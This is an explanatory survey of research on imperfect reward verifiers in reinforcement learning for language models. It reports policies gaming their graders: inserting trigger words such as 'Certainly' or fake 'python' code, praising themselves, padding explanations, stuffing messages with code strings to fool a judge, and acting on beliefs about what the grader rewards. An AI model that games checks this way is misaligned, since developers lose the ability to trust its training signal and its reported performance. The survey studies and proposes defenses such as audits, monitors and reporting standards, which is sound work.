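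GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the signal further. On the hard task, the average gap between GRPO's values for correct and wrong outputs would be about 10.0 with a perfect verifier and large groups. With the judge it is about 3.6, or 36% of the full signal, because false positives make the rewards vary more.

A theoretical analysis that Gupta and Joshi cite predicts that a policy learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, learns nothing at zero and gets worse below it. Experiments on code generation broadly matched this prediction, though false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the verifier was accurate.

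The prediction depends on the verifier's errors being random. If the verifier is equally likely to accept every kind of wrong answer, a policy cannot raise its reward by writing one kind in particular. Real verifiers' errors are rarely random. For example, a judge that accepts a lone colon as an answer will usually accept it again.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested both types of error by planting them in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Some errors were random, and others were systematic, meaning they depended on a property of the output, such as a keyword or the size of the mistake. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2%.

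| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
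| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning. The systematic false negatives in the table did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the formula marker. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector err. Both models then kept learning arithmetic.

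Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy stalled. When it rewarded "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result, and lost the ability to do the calculations.

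To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average value GRPO would give all outputs containing the trigger under a perfect verifier. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than other answers to the same problem. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

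| Trigger phrase | Share of initial outputs | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread during training, whether they were common or rare at first, and accuracy stalled. A phrase that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse if it was common at the start. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering. Less common phrases of this kind tended to disappear as the model learned to answer correctly without them.

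The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. Correct answers always earned a reward, so they were a more reliable way to earn one.

The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does in training. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted approximate answers only if they erred in one direction. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers than the version that allowed errors in both directions, yet it led to worse policies. All 51 phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial outputs, so a random sample of 100 outputs would almost certainly have included any given phrase. An evaluator could have known about these errors and still misjudged their effect. The phrase experiments don't show how often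 a model in training finds triggers that such a sample would miss.

### Why some policies tolerate noisy rewards

Other researchers have found that policies can learn from very unreliable rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming exercises and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of responses. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% that the model reached with accurate rewards. At 30%, it was 2.0 points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible.

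Reversing a whole group is a mild error. It changes the sign of every value that GRPO computes for the group, so the expected signal is 1 − 2p times the original, where p is the share of groups reversed. With 20% of groups reversed, the model still gets 60% of the signal on average. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no wrong answer earned a reward consistently. When they reversed the results of individual responses instead, at a rate of only 10%, the final score was 86.3%, compared with 88.4% for accurate rewards at the same stage.

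Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. There was only one training run per judge. The researchers say that their random errors do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots, so the experiments do not fully support the paper's title.

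Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by distinguishing between kinds of error. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. Another study, which took its wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes, concluded that noisy data is destructive. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Those errors always favour the same wrong answer to a question, so repetition does not average them out.

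Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower the final score if training stops after a fixed number of steps or includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

### Biases planted in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a judge that graded open-ended answers. The reward was the judge's ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. They trained Qwen3-4B eight times, once for each combination of four features (particular words, blessings, self-praise and a rigid format) and two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health questions.

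The policy exploited six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues dated the start of each exploit to the step at which the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also used the first 60 steps to compute an odds ratio, which is below 1 if the feature was less common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploit begins at step |
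|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

As in the arithmetic experiments, features that correlated with good answers tended to spread sooner. Self-praise correlated with poor answers, but the policy still learned to exploit it after more than 450 steps. A developer who stopped training at step 400 would have missed this exploit. No exploit appeared in the other two runs, which rewarded blessings on the instruction task and a rigid format on the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare there and that the policy might have found them with longer training.

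The exploits made the policy worse at its task. On the health benchmark, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another language model, the policy that learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with an unbiased judge, and the benchmark's judge may also have given self-praise higher scores.

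Wang and colleagues also built an auditing agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores in training logs, but has no access to the planted bias or the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began. The agent flagged all six exploited runs and dated the start of each exploit to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step on its own missed three of the six, because a self-congratulatory answer can look normal without earlier answers to compare it with. The comparison included only runs with an exploit, so it doesn't measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

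### Faults in working verifiers

Training has also exposed faults that nobody planted. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for agents that use simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference, and a language model judges free text such as messages. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

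When Froger and colleagues used an initial version of the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its final messages with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers to search tasks. Testing on a sample of labelled attempts could have revealed this fault only if the sample contained such messages, which an agent is unlikely to write before training rewards them. Adding a check on message style stopped the exploit, and no others appeared in follow-up experiments.

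#### Rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges used in training. For each answer to a medical or scientific question, the judges decided which rubric criteria it met. Three stronger models from different companies served as a reference panel. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria according to the panel's majority, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

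Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

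These percentages are much higher than the judges' overall error rates because they cover only the policy's most recent gains. Even in the first period, well over a third of the medical gains under the weak judge were false. On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the other policy kept improving. Each combination of subject and judge had one main training run, but larger policies showed a similar rise with the weak medical judge.

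The types of mistake hardly changed during training. The judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it or merely mentioned the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both. An audit before training could therefore have identified the main types but would have underestimated how often they would occur.

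A better judge did not correct for flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The judge could apply such a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer, because the rubric differed from what the designer wanted.

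#### Leaky tests

Some natural faults do little harm. Gupta and Joshi found that, with the original MBPP tests, training reward rose by 8.37 points but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20 points. Each gap in the tests belongs to a particular exercise, so the policy probably had no general trick to learn. An audit of 16 programs per exercise predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

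### A comparison with an exact reward

Stronger judges and larger test suites are imperfect substitutes for ground truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the right reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model being trained must identify the features that decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check all of them and find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The exact reward is high if the model's answer includes such a set and leaves out irrelevant features.

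They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with several faulty versions of this verifier and measured its progress with the exact version. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
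|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language model as judge | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Ignores irrelevant extra features | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |

When trained against the verifier that ignored extra features, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every output the full score, so 137 of the 150 steps had no training signal. Training against the judge did no measurable harm, but that result comes from a single run. The judge's selection error was also measured on a different set of cases from the other verifiers' errors.

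Selection error alone does not rank the verifiers by the damage they did. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the damage better by also considering whether a verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average, and how many training steps had any signal. For the same amount of selection error reaching the policy, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage. When they repeated the experiments with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from ignoring extra features was smaller in later runs, falling from about 0.22 points in the original experiments to between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later runs.

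This is more encouraging than the arithmetic experiments, because a test before training gave useful warnings. But the test deliberately included padded explanations. An evaluator who hadn't thought to include them might have missed the verifier's main weakness.

### Why error rates go out of date

A verifier's false positive rate is an average over a particular policy's wrong outputs. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong output only if it contains a trigger, and 1% of the initial policy's wrong outputs contain it. The false positive rate is then 1%, and J is 0.99 if there are no false negatives. If training raises the trigger's share of wrong outputs to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 90% and J falls to 0.10, even though the verifier is unchanged. Someone who used the first measurement in the formula would have expected almost perfect training.

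The change can be fast. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the policy's own majority answer served as the reference. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. When a policy can alter the program that grades it, exploits can also disappear and return. In one study, early attempts to exploit the grader failed, the policy went back to doing the task as intended, and later attempts succeeded.

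Training may also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this by changing what a model believes. The researchers train the model on invented documents which say that its grader rewards one behaviour while its users or developers want another. The documents describe both because a model told only about the grader might assume that the users want the same behaviour, and adopt it to help them.

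They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions acted more often on their beliefs about the grader. The test measured which belief the models acted on, not whether they would find real faults in a verifier. But a policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader could deliberately try a suspected weakness instead of finding it by chance. How often the trigger appeared in the policy's earlier outputs would then be a poor guide to how soon the policy would use it.

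### Checks during training

Since the error rates change, developers need to measure them on the policy's own outputs throughout training. This can take few labels, because training makes an exploited failure more common. Suppose a trigger appears in one output in 1,000 at the start and its odds double every ten steps. An evaluator who labels 50 random outputs at the start and every 20 steps afterwards has a 98% chance of seeing the trigger by step 60, when it appears in about 6% of outputs. That takes 200 labels, whereas finding the trigger before training with 95% confidence would take about 3,000. If the evaluator recognises the error, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy and repair the verifier.

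*Rubric Dropout* (2026) automates such a check by grading the policy's answers to new questions every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge always scores slightly higher, the gap stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. The method can miss an exploit that works on both judges, and the paper acknowledges that its stronger judge is not ground truth.

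Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it was no help in deciding when to stop.

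Developers can also use a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. When Egashira and colleagues did this every tenth step, accuracy no longer stalled, though training was slower. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the trusted verifier every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the policy could learn only from the trusted one. If the trusted verifier involved human experts, its cost would be hard to avoid.

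Other remedies change the verifier or the training signal. Hardening a judge after an adversarial search can prevent collapses, but new searches still find failures in it. Mathematical corrections can compensate for random errors that occur at a known rate, but Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested them against exploitable false positives.

Their survey, published in October 2026, ends with a reporting protocol intended to make studies comparable. Its main recommendations are to report:

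- the verifier's exact version and settings, and the separate grader used for evaluation;
- false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training;
- whether the errors are random or systematic, and the results of adversarial tests;
- a trusted measure of performance next to the training reward, for both the final and the best version of the policy;
- results for several runs and more than one family of models.

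The last item addresses a gap, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Measuring error rates only at the start and end could miss an exploit that appeared and faded in between. An accurate final policy also writes few wrong outputs, so measuring the verifier's false positive rate on them takes a large sample.

### What a clean run shows about stronger policies

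A training run without exploits is good evidence about the policy it trained. If none of the run's 128,000 outputs contained a trigger, the trigger was rare throughout that run. The result may not hold for a policy that starts from a different point, trains for longer or is more capable. The limit based on KL divergence helps only if the new policy stays close to one the evaluator has tested.

In the arithmetic experiments, the effect of a verifier's fault depended on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", and its training looked the same as with an accurate verifier, although the same fault had destroyed the other models' accuracy. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the other models only stalled, but the instruction-trained model got worse at most of the tolerances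 tested, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

More capable policies can also exploit a fault that weaker ones do not. In one of the repeat experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, the verifier that ignored extra features did no clear damage to a Phi-3.5-mini model with an initial score of 0.672. After more preparation raised the model's initial score to 0.764, the same verifier reduced its score by 0.087 points. A developer who had tested the verifier only with the weaker version would have considered the verifier safe.

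A run may also look clean because nobody can recognise the errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. Some research tasks have no clear test of success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Training agents to produce work that reviewers approve removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

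Suppose 80% of an agent's reports are correct, 10% contain errors that reviewers catch and 10% contain errors that they miss. If training eliminates the reports that reviewers reject and changes nothing else, about 11% of the remaining reports are wrong, down from 20%. But reviewers used to catch half of the faulty reports and now catch none, so their approval no longer helps to separate good reports from bad ones. The result would be worse if reports with hidden errors were easier to write than correct ones, or more persuasive, because training would then favour them.

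Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect such errors. AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures eventually expose errors. Safety research can rely on this less, because the failure that exposes a wrong conclusion might be a catastrophe.

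The argument is mainly conceptual. Researchers did catch the current misbehaviour it cites, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many present errors are fairly easy to find. There is some direct evidence that training can also produce outputs that fool a second reviewer. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' outputs also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as the gold standard, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Comparing the two judges' scores would probably have given little warning, because both gave high scores to the same flawed writing.
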